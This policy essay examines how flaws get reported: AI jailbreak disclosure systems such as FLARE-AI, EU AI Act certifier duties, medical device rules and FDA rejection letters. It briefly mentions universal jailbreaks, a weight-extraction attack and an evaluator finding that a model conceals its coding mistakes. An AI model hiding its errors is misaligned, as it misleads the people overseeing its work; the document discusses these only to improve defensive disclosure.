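Independent researchers who test a public model without a contract can usually tell others about its flaws, but may not know whom to tell. This matters most for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models, using simple combinations of public techniques. Someone who discovers one has good reason to think other companies should check for it too.

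In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Some belong to developers, others to computer-security organisations or groups that keep public databases of AI incidents. The reporting forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know some of the systems existed.

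They also found that organisations do not, by default, pass on the reports they receive. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with others, but there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. A researcher who wants all these developers to know therefore has to contact each one. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

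This seems to conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's claim that its members have shared vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, but both could be true. Longpre and colleagues compared reporting forms and policies, so they probably would not have seen private exchanges between members. The members may also be more willing to share what their own staff find than what outsiders report. Either way, the researcher who reported the flaw would not know whether anyone else had received the report.

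Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then built a reporting system called FLARE-AI. People reporting a flaw first state whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system does not accept the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. For any other flaw, they must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30.

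FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the researcher chooses which of them get the report. They might include several developers, a government agency and a public database. Researchers can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, the system keeps no central copy, so an attacker cannot break into one place and collect everyone's reports of unrepaired flaws.

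The number of questions on the form was a compromise between researchers, who wanted it short, and developers, who wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A developer needs to know, for instance, whether someone used Claude on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product, because the settings and safeguards may differ. An evaluator checking a related model would need the same details.

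FLARE-AI does not yet solve the problem of finding related models. Its suggestions depend heavily on which model the researcher names. A sample report in the paper describes an attack that used features of OpenAI's public interface to recover part of the weights of two OpenAI models. It names only OpenAI as the affected company and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients. Other developers with similar features would want to know too, but somebody would have to notice the similarity. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

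People could do some of this matching. FLARE-AI can send reports to a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has long coordinated warnings about software flaws. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at the center will review a report and, where necessary, arrange for all the affected companies to hear about it. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system does not usually check whether other companies' products share it. The center's staff can check, but they too would need developers to tell them about undisclosed model ancestry.

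FLARE-AI was available as a working demonstration on 1 July 2026. Anyone could complete and download a report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so researchers could not rely on it to warn every affected company. Zhu and colleagues said they were working with developers and others to connect the rest. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or leads to faster repairs.

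According to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, specialists think FLARE-AI could make AI safer, but warn that it will have to filter out irrelevant reports and win the backing of bodies with enough authority to confirm genuine ones. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues were also concerned that many people may report the same jailbreak in slightly different words. Sending each report to a dozen companies would multiply the work of sorting them. Reviewers at a body such as the CERT Coordination Center could reduce that work by checking each report before passing it on.

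### Evaluators bound by contract

FLARE-AI is meant for models already in use, so it offers little to an evaluator who finds a flaw before release and has agreed to keep it confidential. Professional evaluators have their own rules for warning developers. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, requires them to publish a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be a problem that an attacker could soon use to cause harm and that the developer can fix in a specific way. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and warns developers about them before publishing. It classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws. Evaluator A's finding that a model conceals its coding mistakes would probably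 count as one, because the concealment gives an attacker no obvious advantage and may have no simple fix.

An evaluator could use such a policy to promise to warn the developers of related models too. The promise would be useful for public models, where the evaluator is free to share its findings. For an unreleased model, the developer would also have to agree to it in the contract.

Others want a central organisation to distribute reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would send flaw reports to everyone affected. El Destape reports that a US bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write rules for reporting flaws and keep a central database of those flaws. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects,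 has put forward SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near-misses. If these projects go ahead separately, researchers could face even more forms than Longpre and colleagues counted, unless the organisations behind them agree to accept one another's reports.

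## European certifiers that must report refusals to one another

EU law requires notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to certify products, to tell one another about products they have rejected. A maker of pacemakers, for example, needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell them in the EU. It can choose which one to ask, which makes evaluator shopping possible. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts a similar duty on the certifiers of some AI products. The duty applies whatever the developer would prefer, but it does not cover models such as Claude or GPT themselves.

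### What Article 45 requires

Under the AI Act, a notified body can approve a developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. It can also certify a particular AI system after examining its technical documentation. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 45* sets out who must hear about these decisions:

| Recipient | What the certifier must report unasked | What it must report on request |
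|---|---|---|
| The national authority that supervises it | Every approval or certificate it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws | Its other work, including work abroad and by subcontractors |
| All other notified bodies | Approvals and certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn | Those it has issued |
| Notified bodies that assess "the same types of AI systems" | Relevant information on issues relating to negative results | The same for positive results |

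The notice sent to every notified body can give only the verdict. Certifiers that do similar work should get something closer to a description of the flaw, although the certifier that found it decides what is "relevant". Article 45 does not require anyone to share a test or raw evidence such as transcripts. Certifiers share passes only on request, which makes sense because the next evaluator learns much more from a rare failure than from a pass.

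Article 45 also requires certifiers to follow Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, which protects trade secrets and source code. An AI evaluator with a confidentiality contract faces much the same conflict between secrecy and sharing, but the law resolves it for certifiers. Article 78 does not affect their duty to exchange information, so a certifier cannot hide a refusal because the developer wants secrecy. The certifier can still leave out details that other certifiers do not need. For instance, if a face-recognition system fails mostly on badly lit photographs, the certifier can report that without explaining how the developer trained the system.

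If a certifier fails to meet its obligations, including these duties, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation as a certifier, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission must also investigate when there is reason to doubt that a certifier is meeting its responsibilities, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*.

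Article 45 sets no deadline for telling other certifiers about a refusal, however, so a developer could apply to a second certifier before the first one's notice arrives. The European Commission's *Article 44* lets developers appeal against a certifier's decision, but if an appeal overturns a mistaken refusal, Article 45 does not require the certifier to tell everyone who heard about it, so they would learn of the new certificate only if they asked.

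### What counts as the same type

How much certifier B learns about a flaw depends on whether it assesses "the same types of AI systems" as certifier A. EU law uses "type" in more than one way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes copies of one product with an unchanged design as units of the same "type and model". If "type" had that meaning in Article 45, A would owe an explanation only to certifiers that assess the same product, and such certifiers would rarely exist.

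A broader reading seems more likely. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, contains an almost identical duty, but it concerns certifiers "covering the same products with digital elements", according to Springflod's *Article 49 Information obligation on notified bodies* (2024). The AI Act uses "types" instead of "products", which suggests a wider group.

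The July amendments also added a list of types, Annex XIV, to define what each certifier is competent to assess. Some of its codes describe what a system is for, such as emotion recognition or use in a particular class of regulated product. Others describe the technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound, and a single code, AIH 0301, for generative systems and everything built on a general-purpose model. Certifiers looking for a definition of "types" would probably start with this annex, although it does not mention Article 45.

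Suppose two companies build products on the same open model. One product estimates shoppers' moods from video, and the other is a medical app that estimates pain from a patient's face. Certifier A refuses to certify the first because the underlying model misreads older people's faces. Certifier B, which assesses only medical devices, is about to examine the second.

B should hear of the refusal, because that notice goes to all notified bodies. It is less clear whether A must also explain the flaw. The products share the technology code AIH 0301, but their codes for use differ because they have different purposes. A must give B the relevant information if a shared technology code is enough, but not if the use must match too, even though the same model may misread the same faces in both products.

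Two certifiers of biometric products would have less trouble, since the reporting duty depends on which types of product each certifier assesses, and one certifier can cover several types. BSI, a British certification company, has Dutch accreditation for emotion recognition, remote identification and the sorting of people by their physical or behavioural attributes (BSI, 2026). If BSI refused a product, another certifier accredited for the same types would be entitled to its explanation, even if that certifier was assessing a product with a different use.

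None of the codes records how models are related. AIH 0301 covers both products built on Llama and products built on GPT, although the two models share no known weights. A face-recognition system and a text classifier trained with the same faulty method would have different codes. Article 45 also does not require A to name the model a rejected product was built on, so B might read a full account of the flaw without realising that its own applicant had used the same model.

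### The few AI products that need a certifier

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and developers check most of these themselves. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, does not need to be assessed by a notified body. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can require such an assessment, according to the European Union's amendments.

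The other main group is AI in products that already need certification, such as many medical devices. The certifier checks the AI requirements as part of its usual assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside certification by following official standards, and the July amendments confirm that adding a high-risk AI system does not remove that option. The amendments also moved machinery from this group to a separate regime.

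General-purpose models are outside this system. The Commission supervises their developers directly, partly through a code of practice, and no notified body can refuse a certificate to a new Claude or GPT model. METR and Apollo are not notified bodies when they test these models, so Article 45 does not require them to report anything or entitle them to receive reports.

A certifier could still find a flaw in a general-purpose model while assessing a product built on it. The amendments have special rules for when the same company or group of companies makes both the model and the product. If such a product is a biometric system, its developer applies to the Commission's AI Office, which must pass the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf.

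This arrangement would make evaluator shopping difficult, because the Commission chooses the certifier and would know about any earlier attempt. The result would also go to the AI Office, which supervises the model. The office could become a central body that passes these findings to everyone they concern, though the amendments do not require it to warn companies that have built other products on the same model.

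### What applies at the end of 2026

Article 45 has applied in full since 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 45 is in Section 5. But certifying a product means establishing whether it meets the requirements in Section 2, as the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) make clear. Those requirements will apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

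So for well over a year, certifiers must report refusals but will have few applications to refuse. A developer might ask for an early assessment, but it can sell its system without one. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply can generally stay there without a certificate until their developers significantly change the design.

The EU justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Each member state needs a notifying authority to assess would-be certifiers and then monitor them, according to the European Commission's *Article 28*. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule in naming their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes similar delays for medical device certifiers.

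On 10 March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first to obtain accreditation for biometric systems under the AI Act, and BSI announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. Accreditation is a judgement that an organisation is competent, but an organisation may certify AI systems under the Act only after a notifying authority has separately designated it.

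Certifiers of medical devices and some other regulated products can assess AI in those products while they wait for designation, if the authorities have already checked them for certain qualities, including independence and technical competence. These certifiers have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation.

When a notified body refuses an AI system for the first time, Article 45 requires it to tell the national authority and other certifiers. The article does not require anyone to publish the refusal, so the public may not hear about it.

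### The older rules for medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, is an example of such duties in an established market. Its Article 53, which Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* reproduces, first bars a manufacturer from applying to a second notified body while another is carrying out the same assessment of the same device. The manufacturer therefore cannot run two applications at once and keep the result it prefers.

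If a manufacturer withdraws its application before the certifier decides, the certifier must inform the other certifiers (called notified bodies). When the manufacturer applies to another one, it must also declare the withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal. The second certifier can therefore learn what happened from either the first certifier or the manufacturer. It may still approve the device, because a manufacturer can have honest reasons to apply again.

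Two episodes helped build support for stricter rules. In 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same dangerous design as one its manufacturer had recalled, and found certifiers willing to consider it.

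The implant fraud was mainly a failure of inspection, since the company had deceived a certifier that trusted it. In 2000, the company had wanted to sell a related product, saline-filled implants, in the United States. America's Food and Drug Administration had visited the same factory and sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. But European certifiers had no duty to look for such findings.

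The hip investigation casts doubt on the idea that reporting refusals prevents shopping, because the rules at the time already required notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they had refused. That duty doesn't help if a certifier is lenient from the start, or if it hears of a refusal and approves the product anyway. Both cases require somebody to supervise the certifier.

Under the current regulation, certifiers report through EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. They must use it to inform one another of withdrawn applications, and a separate article requires them to enter refused certificates, which the public can see. The regulation dates from 2017, but certifiers had to use temporary channels until 28 May 2026, when the part of EUDAMED for certifiers and certificates became compulsory.

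### How many refusals, and why

By 28 February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 (about 3%) of the 31,902 applications they had received under the Medical Device Regulation, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The refusal rate among decided applications is higher, because many applications were still awaiting a decision. All 52 notified bodies designated for medical devices supplied figures.

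The count of refusals is not fully reliable. It covers everything since each certifier's designation, so it should never go down, but it fell from 853 to 743 at the end of 2024 and from 1,157 to 918 in the autumn of 2025, both times after certifiers changed how they counted. If organisations with years of practice disagree about what a refusal is, the certifiers of AI products may also disagree about what they have to report.

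Most refusals also reveal little about safety. In survey results the Commission published in August 2025, 39% of refusals were for incomplete applications and 26% were for products outside the certifier's field, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Two years earlier, these two reasons accounted for 75% of refusals, according to Emergo by UL's *MDR and IVDR Notified Body Survey Data Through June 2023*.

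If the 2025 shares applied to all 989 refusals, about 640 would concern missing paperwork or the wrong certifier. About 350 would have other reasons, some of which might also be administrative. A second certifier that saw only the word "refused" would therefore usually be wrong to infer that the device was dangerous. It also needs the reason, and a short standard code would often be enough.

A shared database also reduces correspondence. If each of today's 52 certifiers had to notify the other 51 separately of every refusal, the 989 refusals would require about 50,000 notices, most of them about incomplete files or products in the wrong field. There are fewer evaluators of AI models, but they could face the same problem if they had to report every failed test.

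### Whether the duty stops evaluator shopping

These figures cannot show whether Article 53 has stopped manufacturers from shopping around for a certifier. Finding out would require following refused and withdrawn devices to their next certifier, checking whether it knew their history, and seeing what it decided. The Austrian institute's total includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or transferred, but does not list them separately.

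Even a count of second applications would not show how many manufacturers were looking for a more lenient certifier, because some have legitimate reasons to reapply. The first certifier may have refused the device because it was outside its field, or the manufacturer may have since completed an unfinished file. A second application would be suspicious if the first certifier had found a fault in the device, the manufacturer had not fixed it, and the second certifier did not know about it.

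Manufacturers have also had strong reasons to stay with one certifier. According to IPN, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to assess a product and its maker's quality system, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. A manufacturer that started again with another certifier could lose more than a year of sales. Even finding one certifier was hard when the regulation took effect because there were so few, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the European Union. If manufacturers did shop around less after 2021, these delays might explain it as well as the reporting duty could.

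The delay would be a much weaker deterrent for AI developers. An outside evaluation can take days or weeks, so a developer that disliked the first result could get a second one before its planned release. Deterrence would therefore depend more on the reporting duty, and notices would have to arrive within days.

Manufacturers can also learn a certifier's likely view before Article 53 applies. The *MDR Certification Process Consensus Document* (2026) from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, describes a pre-application stage. A manufacturer could approach several certifiers at this stage, find out which of them doubted its evidence, and apply to another, leaving no refusal or withdrawn application to report. These early contacts also have honest uses, such as checking whether a certifier covers the product. The Austrian survey does not count them.

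The equivalent in AI would be an evaluator's informal warning that a model is likely to fail. A rule limited to final verdicts would not cover such warnings, which would give developers a reason to ask for them. Yet if evaluators had to report every preliminary doubt, developers might stop consulting them early, when faults are easiest to fix. The duty to report could reasonably start with the first test of the model, which produces a result to share.

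### What the AI Act leaves out

The two laws deal differently with a developer that changes certifiers:

| Situation | Medical devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to two certifiers at once | The law forbids this | It must declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere |
| It withdraws before a decision | The certifier tells the others, and the manufacturer declares it when it applies again | Article 45 has no such duty |
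| It applies again after a refusal | The manufacturer must provide information about the refusal | The new certifier depends on the first one's notice |
| The certifier has found a flaw | Article 53 does not require it to explain the flaw to other certifiers | It gives relevant information to certifiers of the same types of system |
| The certifier has news to send | It uses EUDAMED | Article 45 names no channel |

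The most serious omission is a duty to report withdrawn applications. Suppose certifier A tells a developer after ten months that its face-recognition system will fail, and the developer withdraws the next day. A then has no refusal to report. It could still tell certifiers of similar systems, arguing that it has found "issues relating to negative" results. But the assessment never reached a result, and a cautious certifier might keep quiet to avoid a dispute with the developer.

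The declaration that Annex VII of the Act requires from AI developers might close part of this gap. Read literally, it covers an application that the developer lodged elsewhere and then withdrew. However, the developer could change the file and argue that it was no longer "the same application". Under the rules for medical devices, the developer would have to disclose the withdrawal, and A would already have told the other certifiers about it.

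The AI Act requires certifiers to explain more about what went wrong than Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation does. A certifier of AI systems will therefore probably learn more about flaws in competitors' products, while a certifier of medical devices will probably learn more about the history of the product it is reviewing. Knowing about a competitor's flaw is more useful when products share that flaw, while knowing a product's history protects better against evaluator shopping. Europe could require certifiers in both fields to share both kinds of information.

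Neither law makes a certifier find out which products are related. Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended in July, comes closer. Under it, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for that system. The original developer must then tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

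Under Article 25, the original developer would warn the companies that build on its work, and those companies could pass the warnings on to their certifiers. But if a certifier found a new flaw in one of the resulting products, Article 25 would not oblige anyone to tell the original developer or the other companies. The EU has also postponed the article, so developers will not have to give these warnings until December 2027 at the earliest.

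## Rejections the next reviewer may not see: ethics boards and new medicines

In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked whether researchers seeking approval for a study on people should have to tell the ethics board about earlier reviews by other boards, much as European device makers must declare earlier refusals. It dropped the idea in 2006. Companies cannot choose who reviews a new drug in the United States, because only the FDA can approve one. But for decades they could largely decide what to tell everyone else about a rejection. The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in 2025 and has done so on and off since.

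### What the FDA asked in 2002

Nobody in the United States may test a new drug or medical device on people until an institutional review board has approved the study plan, or protocol. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist (Kutz, *Human Subjects Research*, 2009). It can approve a protocol, reject it or ask for changes. Most boards used to belong to universities and similar institutions, but independent boards, some of them for-profit, have taken on more of the work.

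In 1998, inspectors at the federal health department reported that they had heard of "a few situations" in which researchers or sponsors (the companies or institutions behind a study) disliked one ethics board's review and switched to another board without telling it about the first. The inspectors wanted disclosure of earlier reviews to be mandatory. The FDA sought public comments on the idea in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), where it pointed out that the inspectors objected to the second board not knowing about the first board's concerns, not to second opinions.

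The FDA asked about most of what such a rule would have to settle, including who should disclose. Suppose two researchers are using the same protocol at different hospitals, and one learns that the other's board has rejected it. Must she tell her own board, even though she never applied to the other one? The FDA also asked whether a board should be told about a rejection after it has already approved the study. It thought the information could still be useful, since boards keep reviewing studies that are under way.

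It was also unclear what counted as an unfavourable review. A board might reject a protocol outright, approve it with conditions, ask for major changes or ask to review it again. The FDA noted that requiring disclosure of only unfavourable reviews might rest on the assumption that rejections are more likely to be correct than approvals, and that an approval from a board with greater expertise could be just as useful.

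The FDA was also concerned that news of a poorly reasoned first decision might bias the second board and lead it to make a "defensive" decision, particularly if the first board belonged to a famous institution. Knowing the first board's reasons and its members' expertise would help the second board judge how much weight to give the first decision. But boards did not generally have to record why they approved a study, so explaining every decision would mean more work.

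Enforcement would also have been difficult. Researchers would have told only the next board about an earlier review, so the FDA might never have learned that there was an earlier review to disclose.

### The comments and the withdrawal

Robert Nelson, who chaired the review boards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, thought board shopping might be widespread. According to *Under scrutiny*, an article on the public comments, he described two protocols his hospital had recently rejected because of safety concerns and an invasive measurement planned for young children. One sponsor never responded to the board's concerns. The other study was going ahead elsewhere, and Nelson had no assurance that the boards there knew of his board's objections.

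That second study may not have involved shopping for a favorable board. A study at several hospitals may go to several boards anyway, so it can continue elsewhere after one board rejects it, even if nobody tried to avoid that board. The objection would have been just as useful to the other boards.

Two executives at GlaxoSmithKline replied that the FDA did not need a new rule unless there was substantive evidence that existing safeguards were failing. The American Society of Gene Therapy raised legal liability. If a board approved a study that another had rejected, and a participant was then harmed, lawyers could use the earlier rejection against the board that approved it. This could make boards reluctant to approve even good studies that another board had rejected.

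Stacey Berg, who chaired the ethics boards at Baylor College of Medicine, argued that every board must review every protocol fully, so a board gains nothing from learning that another has approved the same protocol. Her argument is weaker for rejections. The FDA had given the example of a board member who knows of animal studies showing that a product is riskier than the consent form states. A second board could review the same protocol carefully and still miss the danger because none of its members knew of those studies.

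Phillips (2002), writing for an association of more than 145 research universities, thought that a few anecdotes did not justify regulation and that a request for comments would probably produce only more of them. She suggested that the FDA commission proper studies first.

The FDA received 55 comments. As it reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), most came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried that running a system for boards to exchange information would add a lot of work without protecting participants any better. Waiting to hear from other boards could also delay reviews. The federal Office for Human Research Protections had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly in research the health department paid for. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not happen or was not a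 big enough problem to justify a rule, though it left itself free to return to the subject.

The lack of first-hand reports is weak evidence that shopping is rare, however. When an applicant shops, the first board sees only that the applicant has left, and the second doesn't know about the first, so boards could not easily tell the FDA how often it happened. As with European devices, finding out would have required following rejected and withdrawn applications to the next reviewer, and the FDA's withdrawal notice mentions no study that did this.

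The objection about workload also applied more to a full exchange between boards than to the simplest version of the FDA's idea, in which a researcher could have declared an earlier rejection on the application form and no board would have had to wait for another. Boards would have had more work if they had needed to write up their reasons.

### The undercover test of 2009

Three years after the FDA withdrew its proposal, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed that a board could approve a dangerous study. Its staff invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. The staff sent a deliberately vague protocol to three independent boards, along with a forged medical licence and a false account of the researcher's career.

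One board approved the study unanimously and asked for only minor edits, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. It also accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. A search of the FDA's public database would have given it reason to doubt that claim. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe".

The second board noticed that the protocol mentioned animal tests and asked for the results. The third wanted a diagram of the planned incisions. Kutz reports that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions and withdrew both applications. An employee of the second board later called the protocol "junk". A member of the third said his board had voted unanimously to reject it and that it was the riskiest he had seen there.

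ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Coast admitted that its system had weaknesses it had not recognised and said it was reforming its reviews. It had also been the victim of a deliberate fraud, and Medical Device Daily reported that it had complained of this before its chief executive testified to Congress. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

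### What one sting can prove

The test proved that boards could disagree sharply about the same protocol, and that an applicant who tried several might find one willing to approve a study that others considered dangerous. It could not show how often real researchers do this. One approval out of three also doesn't give a useful estimate of how many boards are careless. Even if the GAO had chosen the three at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The GAO instead picked boards that required relatively little initial paperwork, and those boards may also have been less thorough.

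The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that Adil Shamoo, a biochemist who has worked on the protection of research subjects, called the system broken. He said that if 10% of America's roughly 10,000 boards were bad, a million people would be at risk. The 10% was a supposition, but it shows why a few lenient boards matter. If one board in ten would approve a dangerous study, an applicant who tried seven at random would have a 52% chance of approval from at least one.

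The FDA's proposed rule probably would not have stopped the fictitious company. It would have required sponsors and researchers to disclose earlier rejections, and someone willing to forge a medical licence would be unlikely to do so. To catch a dishonest applicant, the first board would have to report the rejection. The rule would also need to cover withdrawn applications, as the European rule for medical devices does, because the investigators withdrew their applications from both boards that objected.

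The GAO also set up a review board with invented staff and only a mailbox for an office. It advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered the board with the health department, which did not check the details. A real company sent the board a protocol involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. As with lenient certifiers in Europe, a duty to report rejections would not protect against a board like this.

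Another remedy is to have fewer boards review the same study. Hurley's *FDA proposes new rules to harmonize with Common Rule* describes a later FDA proposal that would generally require a single board for a study at several sites. Boards would then have no objections to pass on to one another, but participants at every site would depend on one board's judgement.

### What companies said about rejected medicines

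When the FDA decides it cannot approve a medicine in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that gives its reasons and often suggests what to do next. A company that tries again returns to the same agency, whose records let the next reviewer learn of the first rejection without being told. When the FDA refused a melanoma treatment from Replimune for the second time, for example, it could point to advice it had given the company since 2021.

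Outsiders knew much less. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) reports that the FDA treated the letters as confidential, whereas the European Medicines Agency had to publish its reasons. In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but drug companies objected that they contained confidential business information, and the agency did not act on the proposal.

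In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers compared 61 letters that the agency sent companies between August 2008 and June 2013 with what those companies chose to disclose in press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. A press release counted as mentioning a reason even if it gave less detail than the letter.

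Eleven of the letters led to no press release, and another 13 led to press releases that gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. The omissions were not confined to drugs that never reached the market. Figures from the study reproduced by Pink Sheet (2015) show that companies gave at least one of the FDA's reasons for 17 of the 25 drugs that were later approved and for 20 of the other 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

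Lurie considered the companies' statements typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). RAPS reports that he saw three possible remedies: companies could publish the letters, they could write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, which would probably require new regulations.

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA found an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters the FDA sent in such cases. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of them and gave 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, or 5%. Most of the reasons were scientific, so few of the refusals were only about missing forms. In both studies, companies disclosed rejections much more often than the reasons for them.

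### Publication since 2025

In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters. It added 89 in September and promised to release future ones promptly. By May 2026 it had published nearly 350, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* (2026), though many were heavily redacted and came out late.

The letters exposed some misleading accounts. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled a company that had told investors the FDA's reasons were unclear. When she read the letters, she found that the agency had been clear and consistent.

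Some companies objected to how the FDA was publishing the letters, and others objected to their being published at all. Capricor, which makes a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy, complained that the agency had not warned it and had misinterpreted its data. In April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm called the releases "unlawful" and said that the FDA had not adequately explained why it was abandoning decades of practice, according to BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*. The company wanted advance notice of publication and ten days to contest it. The firm also listed published letters in which the FDA had failed to redact sensitive information, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters while working to formalize*.

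Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who thinks publication has made companies more accountable, acknowledges that public criticism can hurt the value of small biotechnology companies. Giving companies ten days' notice before publishing a refusal letter would address some of these complaints, and most readers can wait that long, but an evaluator with four days to test an AI model could not.

The work of redacting the letters gives the FDA its own reason to hesitate. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who favoured publication but never introduced it, later said that the obstacle had been a lack of staff to redact the letters, not the industry's objections. Josh Morrison, who heads the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes him in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* and adds that the FDA has still not made clear what it considers an appropriately redacted letter.

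The FDA paused publication of its rejection letters after the April petition and confirmed the pause in July. Days later, it posted 14 more letters, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause in transparency* (2026) reports. One was only a day old, so the agency can publish quickly. In October it again promised to be as open as possible, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). By 12 November it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

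A firmer legal basis might make publication more regular. The FDA has proposed a rule that would end the presumption that even the existence of an application is confidential. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, asked Congress in April for explicit permission to release the letters' contents, but he left the agency in May.

### Knowing about a rejection and knowing the reason

In the GAO's test, all three boards asked for changes or more information. If the boards had recorded only "changes requested", they would have looked equally worried, when one wanted a simpler consent form and the others wanted evidence that the device was safe. If a board knew that the Philadelphia hospital had objected to an invasive measurement in young children, it could check whether its own version of the study still included that measurement. If it knew only that the hospital had rejected something, it would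 have to guess what, and might reject the study to be safe.

Rejections of medicines, like those of European medical devices, often have little to do with whether the product works. According to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, described by BioSpace, more than half of the published rejection letters cite manufacturing problems, and 27% include requests for more data. If a company developing a similar drug doesn't know the reason for a rejection, it might give up on a sound treatment because of another company's manufacturing problems.

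In the summer of 2025, FDA inspectors found contamination at a Novo Nordisk plant in Indiana. Problems at the plant led the agency to reject Scholar Rock's treatment for a muscle-wasting disease that September and a pre-filled syringe of Regeneron's eye medicine Eylea in October. The two products treat different diseases, so a rule that sent the FDA's reasons only to the makers of similar medicines would have missed other companies that used the plant. An evaluator of AI models would likewise need to know the cause of a flaw, such as shared training data, to work out whom to warn.

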